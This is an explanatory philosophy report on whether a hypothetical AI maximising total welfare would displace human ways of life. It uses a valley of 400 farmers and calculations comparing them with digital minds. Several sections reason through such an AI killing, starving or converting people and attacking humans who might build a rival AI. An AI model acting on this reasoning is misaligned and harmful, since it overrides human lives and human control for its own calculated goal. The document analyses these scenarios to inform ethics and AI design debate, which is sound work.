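# Would an AI that maximises total welfare have to displace other human ways of life?

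## What it would mean for an AI to maximise total welfare

Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of welfare over all beings. Philosophers have mostly discussed it as a guide for people, who can affect only small amounts of welfare. Some writers on artificial intelligence have asked what would happen if a very powerful machine had the same aim, and in particular whether it would displace human communities that live by other values.

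Suppose 400 people farm a mountain valley. They get up before dawn to pray, and they keep their day of rest even when rain threatens the cut hay. They refuse machines that would make the work easier, because their grandparents farmed without them and because they think ease is bad for the soul. Most of them would say they live well, but few would call their lives comfortable. Now suppose an AI that aims to maximise total welfare could turn the valley's soil, water and sunlight into computing machinery that runs a great many minds, each far happier than any farmer. By the AI's measure, converting the valley would produce more welfare than leaving it to the farmers.

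Nobody has built an AI with the goal of maximising total welfare or the power to do it, and nobody has shown that a mind running on a computer could be happy.

### The basic terms

Welfare is how well a life goes for the being that lives it. Hedonists equate it with pleasure minus suffering, others with getting what one wants, and others with a list of goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Total utilitarians can hold any of these views, but they all add up welfare across lives. This puts the valley at risk, because creating a new happy being raises the total exactly as much as giving the same amount of happiness to somebody already alive. Other utilitarians hold a "person-affecting" view, which *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) contrasts with the total view. On the person-affecting view, human extinction is bad because of what it does to actual lives, not because future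 happy lives never begin. An AI with person-affecting values would have much less reason to fill the valley with new minds.

Total utilitarians are also impartial, so they count a unit of welfare the same whoever has it. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) gives a formula in which an agent values an outcome by multiplying each being's wellbeing by a weight for how closely that being is connected to the agent, and then adding up the products. An egoist sets the weight at 1 for himself and 0 for everybody else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for every sentient creature. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie somewhere between, and the farmers, who care most for their kin and neighbours, presumably agree.

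Impartiality can lead to priorities very different from ordinary ones, even when no computers are involved. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, ask what follows if moral concern is proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and if an insect has a millionth of the human capacity. There are about ten billion billion insects, so together they would warrant as much moral concern as ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the number now alive.

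An aggregate-welfare AI is a hypothetical, very powerful AI whose final goal is the greatest total welfare. "Final" means that it pursues the goal for its own sake, so it values the farmers only for the welfare in their lives and for whatever they may contribute to producing more. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) describe a "cosmic genie" that grants exactly one wish. The genie can do anything that physics allows, but it cannot do its own moral reasoning, so humans have to give it a moral framework to carry out. An aggregate-welfare AI resembles this genie after somebody has wished for the greatest total welfare.

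*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists nine ways in which digital minds, which run on computer hardware, might get more welfare than humans from given resources. Software is quick and cheap to copy. Hardware may come to cost far less to run than a human body costs to feed and house. A mind on a fast enough machine could have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Evolution made human pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance, but engineers need not give digital minds that feature. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources a super-beneficiary. As an illustration, they imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one.

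The limiting case is hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. By definition, it need not include a person with friends, plans or a name.

The AI would have far more than one valley to work with. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a civilisation leaving Earth could still get to. It excludes the most distant galaxies astronomers can see, because space is expanding and they recede too fast for any ship to catch them. Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which he put at about 10¹³ stars, and estimated in two ways how many people it could hold. If ten billion biological humans can live around an average star, the supercluster has room for 10²³ of them. If instead each star powers computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, then each star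 supports 10²⁵ minds, a million billion times as many as the ten billion biological humans. For an AI that maximises total welfare, the gap between a farm and a machine would be roughly of this kind, if the assumptions hold. They include hardware that nobody has built and the premise that a simulated brain has experiences.

That premise is unproven. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that they assume it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that we do not know what consciousness is, which entities have it or how to test for it. Some experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that a welfare capacity 1,000 times a human's was a meaningful notion, while others thought that minds with that capacity would need breakthroughs unlikely to come within ten years of the first digital mind. The doubt about meaning is more serious, because if nobody can compare welfare across such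 different minds, the AI has no sum to maximise, whereas a delay only postpones the farmers' problem.

If digital minds turn out to feel nothing, the AI would have no reason to build the machinery. It might still conclude that the valley could hold more people than it does, living more comfortably and praying less. The farmers would therefore be less likely to be displaced, but they would still be at risk.

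The problem dates to 1974, when Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Bostrom extended the problem to a cosmic scale in 2003, and in a 2014 book he considered turning almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium while keeping the Milky Way for humans. In 2020 Shulman and Bostrom dropped the word "monster" as potentially offensive and set out how such beings might come about. Baum and Owe generalised the idea of a reserved region in 2022. In their version, Earth and its surroundings stay with existing life, and the rest of the accessible cosmos goes to whatever has the most moral value. More recently the dispute has moved closer to the companies that build AI. The expert survey appeared in 2025. In 2026 Hendrycks offered his weighted formula as an alternative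 to utilitarianism, and the blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* attacked it. That September, AI Frontiers published *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary which charges that utilitarians inside AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful machines.

### Four ways to lose a way of life

A way of life is a lasting pattern of practices, attachments and ideals that a community shares. It may not be aimed at welfare at all, and it can end even if every member of the community survives. To displace a way of life is to end it by killing its members, withdrawing their resources, converting them or absorbing them. None of these is in itself a loss of total welfare. Each changes the total only by the welfare it destroys or adds, which differs a good deal among the four.

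If the AI kills the farmers, it counts their pain and fear, and the happiness of the years they would have had, as losses. It counts nothing further for the wrong of killing. Bostrom uses a round figure of 40 remaining years per person when he estimates the loss to the living from sudden extinction. At that rate, killing 400 farmers loses 16,000 years of life. At the illustrative ratio of 120 to one, the energy that used to sustain them would run 48,000 digital minds. If each of these were only as happy as a farmer, they would make up the loss in four months.

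The AI could also leave the farmers alone but take what they live on, even if nobody intends this. Shulman and Bostrom describe how it could happen through ordinary economics. If people keep copying digital minds for as long as the copies earn more than they cost, wages fall towards the cost of running a machine, which may be less than a human needs to buy food. A universal basic income might not help, because if digital minds have an equal claim to it and multiply quickly, each payment has to shrink until it no longer keeps a human alive. The resulting hunger, cold and early deaths count against total welfare much as killing the farmers would, but are spread over more years. The difference between killing people and letting them starve, which matters a great deal in law and in most people's morality, does not affect the total.

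Conversion leaves the farmers alive but changes what they care about. A persuasive enough AI might win the valley's children over to a life of comfort within a few years. Or it might redesign the farmers' brains so that they enjoy rest and find prayer boring. If the converts are happier, total welfare rises on a hedonistic theory, and the honesty of the persuasion matters only through its effects. (On a theory that identifies welfare with getting what one wants, the parents' wish that their children keep the faith may also matter.) Shulman and Bostrom point out that radically altering a biological human may take more resources than building a happy mind from scratch. A converted farmer would also still need a field to feed him. An AI that cared only about the sum might therefore regard conversion as only a partial improvement.

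In absorption, nobody forces the community to change. Some of the children marry out, some take implants, and a few generations later their descendants live partly or wholly as software. The last person to keep the day of rest dies old and contented. Baum and Owe mention that when humans merge with their machines, preservation and replacement become hard to tell apart, but they set this case aside to concentrate on ones where humans clearly disappear. Absorption may be the most likely of the four endings for the valley. Total welfare need not fall at any point, since each generation might live better than the one before, but by the end nobody farms or prays as the 400 did.

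### Three separate questions

Writers on the subject often move, without saying so, between three questions that can have different answers: whether an AI that maximises total welfare would displace the farmers, whether it would be right to do so, and whether people should build such an AI.

Whether the AI would displace other human ways of life is a question of prediction. The answer depends on the AI's goal, its rivals, how sure it is of its own estimates, and how much welfare would be lost in displacing people. Whether displacement would be right is a moral question, which people can ask even if no such AI ever exists. Baum and Owe call their version the Difficult Question: should anyone replace humans with something superior in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die as a result? People must also decide whether to build the AI, without knowing the answers to the first two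 questions or being certain that it would have the goal they intended. Someone might think displacement would be right and still predict that the AI would leave people alone, because a fight would lose more welfare than displacement could gain. Someone else might expect the AI to displace people, think this wrong, and oppose building it for that reason.

Hendrycks compares a world of a billion deeply fulfilled humans with a world of a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. The second has more total welfare, so he argues that utilitarianism seems to demand that we trade the first for it. A critical blog post, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, replies that ranking one world above another is different from replacing one with the other. This is a good reply for humans, who can accept the ranking and also accept a rule against killing. But it gives the farmers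 little protection from an AI that maximises total welfare, because such an AI by definition acts on the ranking alone. If replacing them would raise the total, even after counting all the welfare lost in the change, nothing in the AI's goal would prevent it.

We can also doubt a moral principle because of what it implies. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that if certain familiar ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves far less priority than it now gets. One of them is tempted to accept that conclusion, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that leads to it. A reader who finds the clearing of the valley monstrous is in the second position, and needs to explain which principle to replace or qualify.

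Timing matters when building such an AI, because people can decline to create super-beneficiaries only before they exist. Shulman and Bostrom treat the question of creating these beings separately from the question of living alongside them. One reason not to create them is that they would then have a dominant claim on scarce resources.

AI Frontiers argues that because total utilitarianism can recommend replacing humans, people who hold it should not be guiding AI development. The essay acknowledges that none of the people it names may want human extinction, but it expects that utilitarians forced to choose between guaranteed human survival and near-maximum welfare would choose welfare. For the number of people involved, it relies on a single estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think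 AI will be morally superior.

Total utilitarianism supports building such an AI less strongly than the essay suggests, because the theory itself gives strong reasons to be careful. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, and a hurried attempt at an aggregate-welfare AI might produce a machine that fills the galaxies with something that has no welfare. But by existential risk he means the risk that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out or permanently loses its potential, and a future with many happy digital minds and no farmers need not count as either.

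## The argument that human ways of life would have to go

Suppose that somebody builds an aggregate-welfare AI anyway, and that it works as its builders intended. The case for expecting it to displace the farmers, along with everybody else who lives by other values, has four premises:

1. The AI must do whatever yields the greatest total welfare.
2. Resources are limited, and whatever goes to one use is not available for another.
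3. Some other use of the resources that humans occupy would yield more welfare.
4. The AI can switch those resources to the better use at a cost smaller than the gain.

Therefore the AI must make the switch, and the ways of life that depend on those resources end. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise.

Premise 1 comes almost directly from the usual definition of utilitarianism. In the version that Knutsson (2017) uses, an act is right when no available alternative would produce a greater total of well-being, and wrong otherwise, however small the difference. In a case Knutsson calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill every sentient being on the planet and replace them with others, perhaps sentient machines, so that the future sum of well-being is slightly greater. By this criterion, doing so would be right, even if Earth were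 already a paradise without any suffering, as long as the replacements had slightly more well-being in total. So however happy the farmers were, to avoid being displaced they would have to produce more happiness from their soil and sunlight than anything else the AI could put there.

None of this requires the AI to be hostile. Economists call the value of the best alternative that one gives up an opportunity cost. A council that builds houses on a football pitch need not dislike football. On the illustrative figures that Shulman and Bostrom use, the opportunity cost of the farm is the 48,000 digital minds that the same energy could run, and the farmers incur it just by eating. They could be peaceful, and even devoted to the AI, without changing the sum. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a utilitarian philosopher whom Knutsson quotes, writes about replacement with real warmth. He pictures a night sky in which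 every light is a blissful robot, and he hopes we will be glad for those who take our place. (Knutsson allows that Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual replacement in mind.)

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* makes nearly the same argument but addresses it to people. He writes that land, energy, effort and raw materials are finite and that artificial creatures could one day make better use of them, so humanity should arrange its own extinction. He relies on the principle that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who will exist. Most people already accept that it is wrong to enrich ourselves a little while greatly harming future generations, for example by warming the climate, and Shiller sees no good reason to accept that principle and reject his own.

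Shiller rules out force and suicide; people would instead have fewer children, or none. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take part, and he accepts that readers may treat the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. An AI that maximises total welfare would observe Shiller's limits only where doing so raised the total.

### What could yield more welfare than people

Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a utility monster, a creature that gains more from any resource than everybody else loses by giving it up. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) called this a weak objection. He argued that the creature's life would have to be millions of times more worth living than ours for it to make the best use of all mankind's resources. He thought that we cannot imagine such a life even dimly, and that we cannot test a moral principle on a case we cannot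 imagine.

But Parfit also described a monster that we can imagine. It is an enormous population of people who never suffer but have nothing except muzak and potatoes, so that their lives are barely worth living. If there are enough of them, their happiness adds up to more than that of ten billion people with excellent lives. (Rival population theories disagree about whether that makes the outcome better.)

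Parfit's complaint about Nozick does not help the farmers, because an AI can add up welfare without imagining what it is like to have it. His example of a large population makes matters worse for them, since it shows that premise 3 does not depend on anybody being superhumanly happy. Parfit thought that, in practice, limited resources would prevent us from reaching the greatest sum through a vast, drab population. Even people who live on potatoes need land to grow them, but digital minds might need much less land.

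In Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, ten digital minds run for twelve months on the energy one human uses in a month, which gives the ratio of 120 to one. If each mind is as happy as a farmer, replacing farmers with digital minds multiplies welfare by 120. If each is a hundredth as happy, the switch still yields 1.2 times as much welfare. Keeping the farmers produces more welfare only if a digital mind has less than 1/120 of a farmer's welfare. Shulman and Bostrom's figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows the true ratio.

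The nine routes they list include a low cost of living, speed of thought and fast reproduction. Population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within part of one lifetime.

Speed and copying add less to the argument than they seem to. Running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, so the same hardware yields about as many subjective years from one fast mind as from two slow ones. Copying affects how soon the AI could fill the valley, but not how much welfare each acre would yield once the valley was full. That yield would be higher because digital minds would need fewer resources to live than humans do.

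Two routes concern pleasure. Engineers could make a mind that spends more of its time enjoying itself, by leaving out boredom and much of the suffering that evolution gave us. More speculatively, they could build minds capable of more intense pleasure than any human has felt. Shulman and Bostrom think this is possible because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no meal or mating has as much at stake per second. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and a designer would not have to keep that imbalance.

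If welfare means getting what one wants, designers could make minds whose wants take few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or one that wants a particular red button to be pressed at least once. Some philosophers think that satisfying unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, doesn't add to welfare. Designers could avoid this objection by giving digital minds desires much like ours, for love, knowledge and achievement, and satisfying them in virtual reality.

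Designers might instead give minds extremely strong preferences, though this route is less certain to work. Standard decision theory measures the strength of a preference only against the same agent's other preferences, so comparing two agents requires a common scale. Some proposed scales give every agent equal weight, which mostly rules out extremely strong preferences but may also mean that a digital thermostat counts as much as a person.

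On theories of welfare that list several goods, a digital mind could have more of each than a human can. It might keep up more deep friendships, and for longer, or start life with so much moral knowledge and such good motives that it never did anything wrong.

The last argument concerns the size of minds. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the AI gets the most welfare from vast numbers of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster, it gets the most from a few huge ones. Human-sized minds would be best only if welfare happened to grow faster than resource use up to about our size and more slowly beyond it. Even then, the human design would probably not be the best, since much of our cortex processes detailed vision, and blind people seem no less aware than sighted people.

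Shulman and Bostrom argue that having so many routes makes it more likely that at least one will work. This is fair up to a point, because a critic who rules out super-strong preferences still has to answer the argument from the cost of living. But the routes are not independent, since most of them yield no welfare unless machines can have experiences. One discovery about consciousness could therefore rule out most of them at once.

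Shulman and Bostrom then ask what would follow if such beings already existed. From a simple utilitarian perspective, and assuming perfect compliance, we ought to transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this; they prefer a compromise in which humans keep a very small share. Perfect compliance means that everybody does what the theory requires, including the people who would starve, so nobody resists by hiding food or sabotaging power lines. The utilitarian conclusion therefore assumes most of premise 4. It also qualifies premise 3, because it lets humanity perish only if humans are no longer useful.

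### Must the AI choose the best option?

Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, objects to the maximising form of utilitarianism, which premise 1 assumes. If every act that fails to do the most good is wrong, no act can be admirable without being required. On this view, someone who gives away 90 per cent of her income does wrong if giving 91 per cent would have done more good.

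The philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing, a relaxed version of the theory on which an act is right if its results are good enough. *The Scalar Approach to Consequentialism* accepts that satisficing makes morality less demanding, but objects that any threshold is arbitrary, even one set at the maximum. It favours dropping the threshold and ranking acts as better or worse, so that the reason to choose one act over another is as strong as the difference in goodness between them. Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, still sees a practical use for words like "right", because many people find it easier to follow simple commands than to weigh reasons of different strengths.

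On the scalar view, clearing the valley is better than leaving it, and there is a strong reason to clear it, but no obligation to do so. Some philosophers want to keep moral obligation. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, denies that every threshold must be arbitrary and thinks that abolishing "ought" would matter more than Norcross allows. *Degrees and Demands* argues that morality does make demands, though sometimes in degrees.

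Scalar utilitarianism lets people avoid saying that displacement is required of them, but the AI would displace the farmers even if Norcross is right. Premise 1 can be read as a claim about how a machine works. A chess program built to play the highest-scoring move will play it, though nobody thinks it has a moral duty to do so. Likewise, an AI built to take the highest-ranked option will clear the valley whether or not clearing it is obligatory.

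The conclusion could change if designers built an AI that satisfices, which means it stops when it has produced enough welfare. Suppose it aims for 99 per cent of the welfare it could produce. It could then leave the valley alone, because the valley is a tiny part of the whole, but it could also clear it. The farmers' survival would depend on whatever rule the designers used to break ties. If the AI was unsure whether it had reached 99 per cent, it would also have a reason to take a little more land to be safe. This AI would have a different goal from the one in the argument. That may be a good reason to build it instead, but premise 1 remains true of an AI that aims at the greatest total welfare.

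### Is there enough for everybody?

Premise 2 can look absurd because the reachable universe is so large. An AI that could use whole galaxies would seem to have no need for a hay meadow.

Suppose that the AI could control *N* units of resources, each yielding *d* units of welfare in its best use, and that the farmers occupy one unit and get *h* from it. If the AI leaves them alone, total welfare is (*N* − 1)*d* + *h*. If it takes their unit as well, total welfare is *Nd*. The difference, *d* − *h*, is the same however many resources the AI controls. On the energy figures, sparing the valley means 47,600 fewer happy lives at any one time, because it would support 400 farmers instead of 48,000 minds.

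This feels wrong because we get less out of things as we have more of them. A coin usually matters less to a millionaire than to a beggar. But a new happy mind adds as much to total welfare when a trillion trillion others already exist as it would if it were the first. With abundance, sparing the farmers loses only a tiny fraction of the total, but an AI that cares only about the total still counts that loss in full.

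If resources were infinite, total welfare might be infinite whatever happened to the valley, and the AI's goal would give it no basis for choosing what to do. But the reachable universe is finite. The AI might also, for a time, have more land than it could use. If it owned whole planets but had too few factories to build on them, leaving the valley to the farmers would have no opportunity cost until it had built enough factories to use the land. This could protect the farmers early on, but it would not last if digital minds multiplied as Shulman and Bostrom expect, since they think that growth would continue until natural resources became the limit.

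### Would the machines really do better?

The most obvious objection to premise 3 is that machines may feel nothing. Shiller assumes that they can be conscious and argues briefly that if artificial neurons can do everything natural ones do, artificial creatures could behave just as we do. We would then be under pressure to credit them with experiences, as we already do with other animals. He thinks it very reasonable to reply that we could never know whether we had created an artificial mind. But he adds that this reply leaves the moral question unanswered, and that anyone who relies on it may have to face the question again when people understand minds better.

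An AI unsure whether the machines were conscious would presumably multiply the welfare at stake by the probability that it is real. At a ratio of 120 to one, a 10 per cent chance that the machines are conscious would make their expected welfare 12 times the farmers', and a 1 per cent chance would make it 1.2 times. The AI would favour the farmers only if it put the chance below 1 in 120, or about 0.8 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the ratio. If digital minds were only five times as efficient as people, the AI would need to be more than 20 per cent confident that they were conscious before it favoured them.

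An AI that maximises expected total welfare would not keep some humans merely as insurance against the machines turning out to have no welfare. People buy insurance because a large loss hurts them more than a series of small premiums. To the AI, a certain loss of 10 units of welfare is exactly as bad as a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000. It would keep the farmers as a backup only if they could raise expected welfare, such as by noticing the mistake and correcting it.

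Humans might also be useful to the AI, as Shulman and Bostrom's proviso allows, but that would not protect them if something else would be more useful. A farmer would have to contribute more than the 120 digital minds that could run on his share of the energy, and he is unlikely to do that by growing hay. Humans might be more valuable as evidence. Only they can report what a human life feels like, so an AI trying to work out which arrangements of matter are happy might want to study them. This would protect a sample of people for as long as the research lasted, but it would protect their day of rest only if the AI was studying that practice.

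Instead of replacing the farmers, the AI could try to make them happier. Shiller considers a similar proposal and replies that human bodies are hard to alter, and that even a perfected human would need food and space. The AI could avoid these problems by moving the farmers onto computers, where they might need no more energy than other digital minds. But a digital farmer who gets up before dawn to pray would still be using hardware that could run a mind designed for bliss.

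Shiller would allow a token number of humans to stay in small communities for the sake of diversity. An AI that maximises total welfare would value this diversity only if it made somebody's life go better.

### Would the switch cost too much?

Premise 4 depends on how the humans could respond. In *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked utilitarians whether they accepted the verdict on Suboptimal Earth. Carl Shulman, who says he is not a utilitarian, replied that acting on that verdict would normally be self-defeating. He argued that utilitarians who are prepared to trample on everyone else end up in conflict, which destroys value, when they could have committed not to do so and gained from trade.

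Knutsson answered with the case of a ruler so powerful that he can ignore what others want. Shulman thought that even this ruler should worry about meeting aliens or living in a computer simulation run to study him. But he conceded that the case could be set up to rule out such possibilities, and that the ruler would then commit atrocities. He took this as a reason for everyone else to stop such a person from gaining power. His concession means that the prospect of a damaging conflict protects the farmers only while somebody can fight back.

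Killing the 400 farmers loses roughly 16,000 years of life. Suppose that they and their allies resist, and the fighting destroys a thousand times as much, or 16 million years. The machinery in the valley gains 47,600 years of happy life every year, so it makes up the loss in about 340 years, which is a short time for an AI that plans over the lifetimes of stars.

The calculation changes if the AI might lose a fight. Suppose that humans hold the resources of one star and the AI expects to get the rest of the Virgo Supercluster, which has about 10¹³ stars. The extra star is then worth fighting for only if the risk of losing everything is below about one in ten trillion. Abundance does help the farmers here, because it gives the AI far more to lose, even though it leaves the value of their land unchanged. But leaving humans alone is also risky, since they might build a rival AI. If the AI thought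 peace more dangerous than war, the same calculation would favour attacking.

The AI might avoid a fight by waiting. Shiller's gradual extinction needs no violence, and he sees no reason why the last humans should be miserable, since they would have each other and their artificial successors for company. But the AI would count the delay as a greater loss than the killing. If the farmers stopped having children and the AI took over the valley only after the last of them died, eighty years later, it would lose about 3.8 million years of digital life, compared with 16,000 years of human life if it killed them at once. It would wait only if using force would bring further losses or risks large enough to outweigh that difference.

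The AI could also be wrong about whether machines are happy or how much energy they need, and it could not bring the farmers back. This is a good reason to delay. Leaving the valley alone for another year would forgo at most 48,000 years of digital life, while a year of research might prevent the AI from filling whole galaxies with machines that feel nothing. But this reason weakens as the research progresses. The case for having the AI follow a fixed rule against killing would also weaken as the AI became better at predicting the results of its actions. Some utilitarians, including R. M. Hare, recommend such rules to people largely because people calculate badly when they are tempted or in a hurry.

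The argument survives these objections, but only in a conditional form. The AI will take the valley if it really maximises total welfare, thinks efficient digital happiness is likely enough, and can take the valley without endangering much else. Nobody can yet say whether digital happiness is likely enough. The danger of taking the valley depends on the AI's power, so the same AI might leave the farmers alone while it has strong rivals and displace them once it has none.

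Wei Dai, another contributor to richard_ngo's thread, imagined a future in which almost all humans are utilitarians and have colonised the whole universe, leaving no spare stars. Somebody then invents a way to replace them with beings who have greater well-being, and hardly anybody resists. He suggested that utilitarianism would endorse humans voluntarily replacing themselves. One reader found this much less repugnant than killing people who object. But hardly anyone in this future would still live as the farmers do, because nearly everybody would already share the AI's values before the replacement began.

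## How the answer changes with the theory of welfare and the way it is summed

So far this report has mostly treated welfare as happiness and assumed that the AI adds it up. Designers could build an AI that still aims only at welfare but defines it differently, or combines the welfare of different beings by a rule other than addition. Some of these changes would save the farmers, but fewer than one might expect.

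Suppose the AI controls 10,000 units of resources. A unit spent on human life yields 1 unit of welfare, and a unit spent on digital minds yields 1,000. If the AI gives everything to humans, total welfare is 10,000. If it gives everything to digital minds, the total is 10,000,000. If it gives one unit to humans and the rest to digital minds, the total is 9,999,001. An AI that maximises the total gives humans nothing, because giving them one unit of resources would lower total welfare by 999, even though that loss is only about 0.01 per cent.

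### What counts as welfare

On hedonism, a way of life matters only for how it makes people feel. If a farmer feels at peace when he prays before dawn, the AI counts the peace but not the prayer itself, or the fact that his grandmother prayed in the same place. A digital mind that felt the same peace for the same length of time would add just as much to the total, without needing the prayer or the place.

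If welfare is getting what one wants, the farmers' wish that their way of life should continue counts directly. But taking their unit adds 1,000 to total welfare and removes 1 plus the value of the wish, so the AI would spare them only if the wish is worth more than 999 times everything else in their lives. The AI can also fill the valley with minds whose wants take few resources to satisfy.

Other people's wishes could help the farmers more. Suppose that the digital minds on the other 9,999 units also want the valley to survive, and that granting this wish adds 0.1 to the welfare from each of those units, a ten-thousandth of what the unit already yields. Their total gain of 999.9 slightly exceeds the 999 lost by keeping the farmers, so the AI would preserve the valley because a great many strangers mildly wanted it to. An AI designing minds from scratch would have no reason to give them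 this wish, since it could give them one that it could grant without any loss of welfare. But digital minds might have the wish anyway if they began as copies of people. An equally widespread mild dislike of the farmers would count against them in the same way.

Preference theories also remove the farmers' defence that machines may feel nothing. Shulman and Bostrom point out that we can credit a machine with preferences without any controversial assumption about consciousness, because we can define a preference by the part it plays in explaining what a goal-directed system does. If machines turned out to feel nothing, a hedonist would no longer have a case for clearing the valley, but a preference theorist still would, unless a preference adds to welfare only when its owner can feel joy or stress about it.

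Objective-list theories count several goods, some of which depend on more than how a person feels. Someone who wrongly believes he has friends lacks the good of friendship. The farmers do well on some of these goods, since they have known one another all their lives and keep a hard farm going by hand. But digital minds might have more. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship may consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared past, which designers could produce more efficiently than human life does. Even if that misses something about friendship, the AI could build digital minds that have ordinary friendships. To avoid displacement, the farmers need a good that machines cannot have, such as working the land their great-grandparents worked, and a theory that gives it enormous weight. Philosophers' lists usually name general goods, such as knowledge and moral virtue, rather than such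 specific ones.

The theory of welfare affects what replaces the farmers. One reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that if the AI repeatedly copied the happiest life, each copy would remember friends who did not exist. On preference and objective-list theories, those lives would go badly, so an AI with such a theory would build societies of digital minds that really knew one another. Many people would find these societies far more attractive successors than hedonium. The societies might yield less than 1,000 units of welfare per unit of resources, but the AI would still clear the valley unless they yielded less than 1.

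### Other ways of adding up

Changing the rule for combining welfare can protect humans even if the ratio stays at 1,000 to one. Most alternative rules lack separability, a convenient feature of total utilitarianism. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) defines a rule as separable if, for any populations *X*, *Y* and *Z*, *X* together with *Z* is better than *Y* together with *Z* exactly when *X* is better than *Y*. With a separable rule, the AI can decide what to do with the valley without knowing who lives in another galaxy or how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

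Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, shows how hard it is to find a rule that keeps humans. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare, again a ratio of 1,000. He then considers a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, which says that swapping one human for ten such minds always makes the world better. If the humans in a world full of them are swapped one after another, every swap is an improvement, and "better than" carries along the chain, then the best world has no humans. Anyone who wants to keep some humans has to deny that every swap is an improvement.

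The table scores the three ways of dividing the resources. It uses Hong's ten minds per unit except in the row for tiny minds.

| Rule | All human | All digital | One unit for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,999,001 |
| Sum of the square roots of each being's welfare | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 999,901 |
| Average welfare | 1 | 100 | 99.999 |
| Average welfare, with tiny digital minds | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010000001 |
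| Welfare of people already alive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total welfare with a ceiling | 0.5 | 0.9990010 | 0.9990009 |

The square roots represent prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This view still favours replacing one human with ten digital minds, even though humans would be much worse off than digital minds, because each digital mind contributes 10 after the square root is taken. Hong adds that even if welfare above the best human level counted for nothing, the swap would replace one happy being with ten that were at least as happy.

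On the average view, the best world is the one with the highest welfare per head. The farmers do badly here too, because they pull the average down. But if the AI gets its 1,000 units of welfare from 100,000 tiny minds with 0.01 each, the all-human world has a much higher average. So on this view, the AI would have reason to replace people with a smaller number of blissful minds, but not with a huge number of barely happy ones.

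Even that protection depends on who else exists. Tarsney and Thomas show that when a large enough background population is unaffected by a decision, the average view ranks options almost as if it subtracted that population's average welfare from each new being's welfare and added up the results. Applied to the tiny minds, their formula for the required background size implies that about 991,000 beings with an average welfare of zero would be enough to make the all-digital world better than the all-human one. The real background includes past humans and animals and perhaps distant aliens, and Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is many times larger than today's human population. If its average welfare were well above 0.01, the all-human world would again be better. The AI's decision about whether to clear a hay meadow would therefore depend on how happy extinct animals were. Parfit objected to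 the average view on similar grounds, arguing that whether people should have children cannot depend on research into ancient Egypt.

Person-affecting views count only gains and losses to particular people. For the table, suppose that everybody now alive lives on one unit of resources, that the other 9,999 units are empty, and that killing someone makes that person worse off. New beings, human or digital, then add nothing to the score. The all-human world and the world that leaves humans a single unit score the same, and both score higher than the all-digital world. This is the only rule in the table under which sparing a small human community does not lower the score.

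But it protects people now living, and a way of life needs children to continue. If the farmers' great-grandchildren are never born, the only people worse off are the living farmers who hoped for them. An AI with this goal could give every living farmer a comfortable old age and take the valley after they die.

It gets little guidance after that. Hong shows why with an imaginary digital mind called Super Siri. Suppose that a future world with Super Siri is exactly as good as one in which a human lives instead. Now make Super Siri a hundred times happier and leave everybody else alone. This improved world is better than the first, so it must also be better than the world with the human. Yet nobody in it is better off than they would have been in the human's world, because Super Siri would not have existed there. A strict person-affecting view cannot allow this, so it has to treat the two original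 worlds as impossible to compare. An AI that cannot compare its two options has no reason either to keep the humans or to replace them.

These views also stop favouring humans once digital minds exist, because the interests of those minds then count too. The AI could take the farmers' electricity and use it to speed up a mind that is already running, which would benefit that mind.

The strict person-affecting view also faces a well-known objection that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose people can either conserve their environment or exploit it. Exploiting it raises the welfare of those now alive from 100 to 110 but leaves later generations with only 50. If they conserve it, different people are born later and have 100. Most of us think they should conserve, but on the strict view exploiting is no worse, since the people who live at 50 would otherwise never have existed. Weaker versions,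 which treat the effect on particular people as one consideration among several, can condemn exploitation, but they can also approve of replacing humanity.

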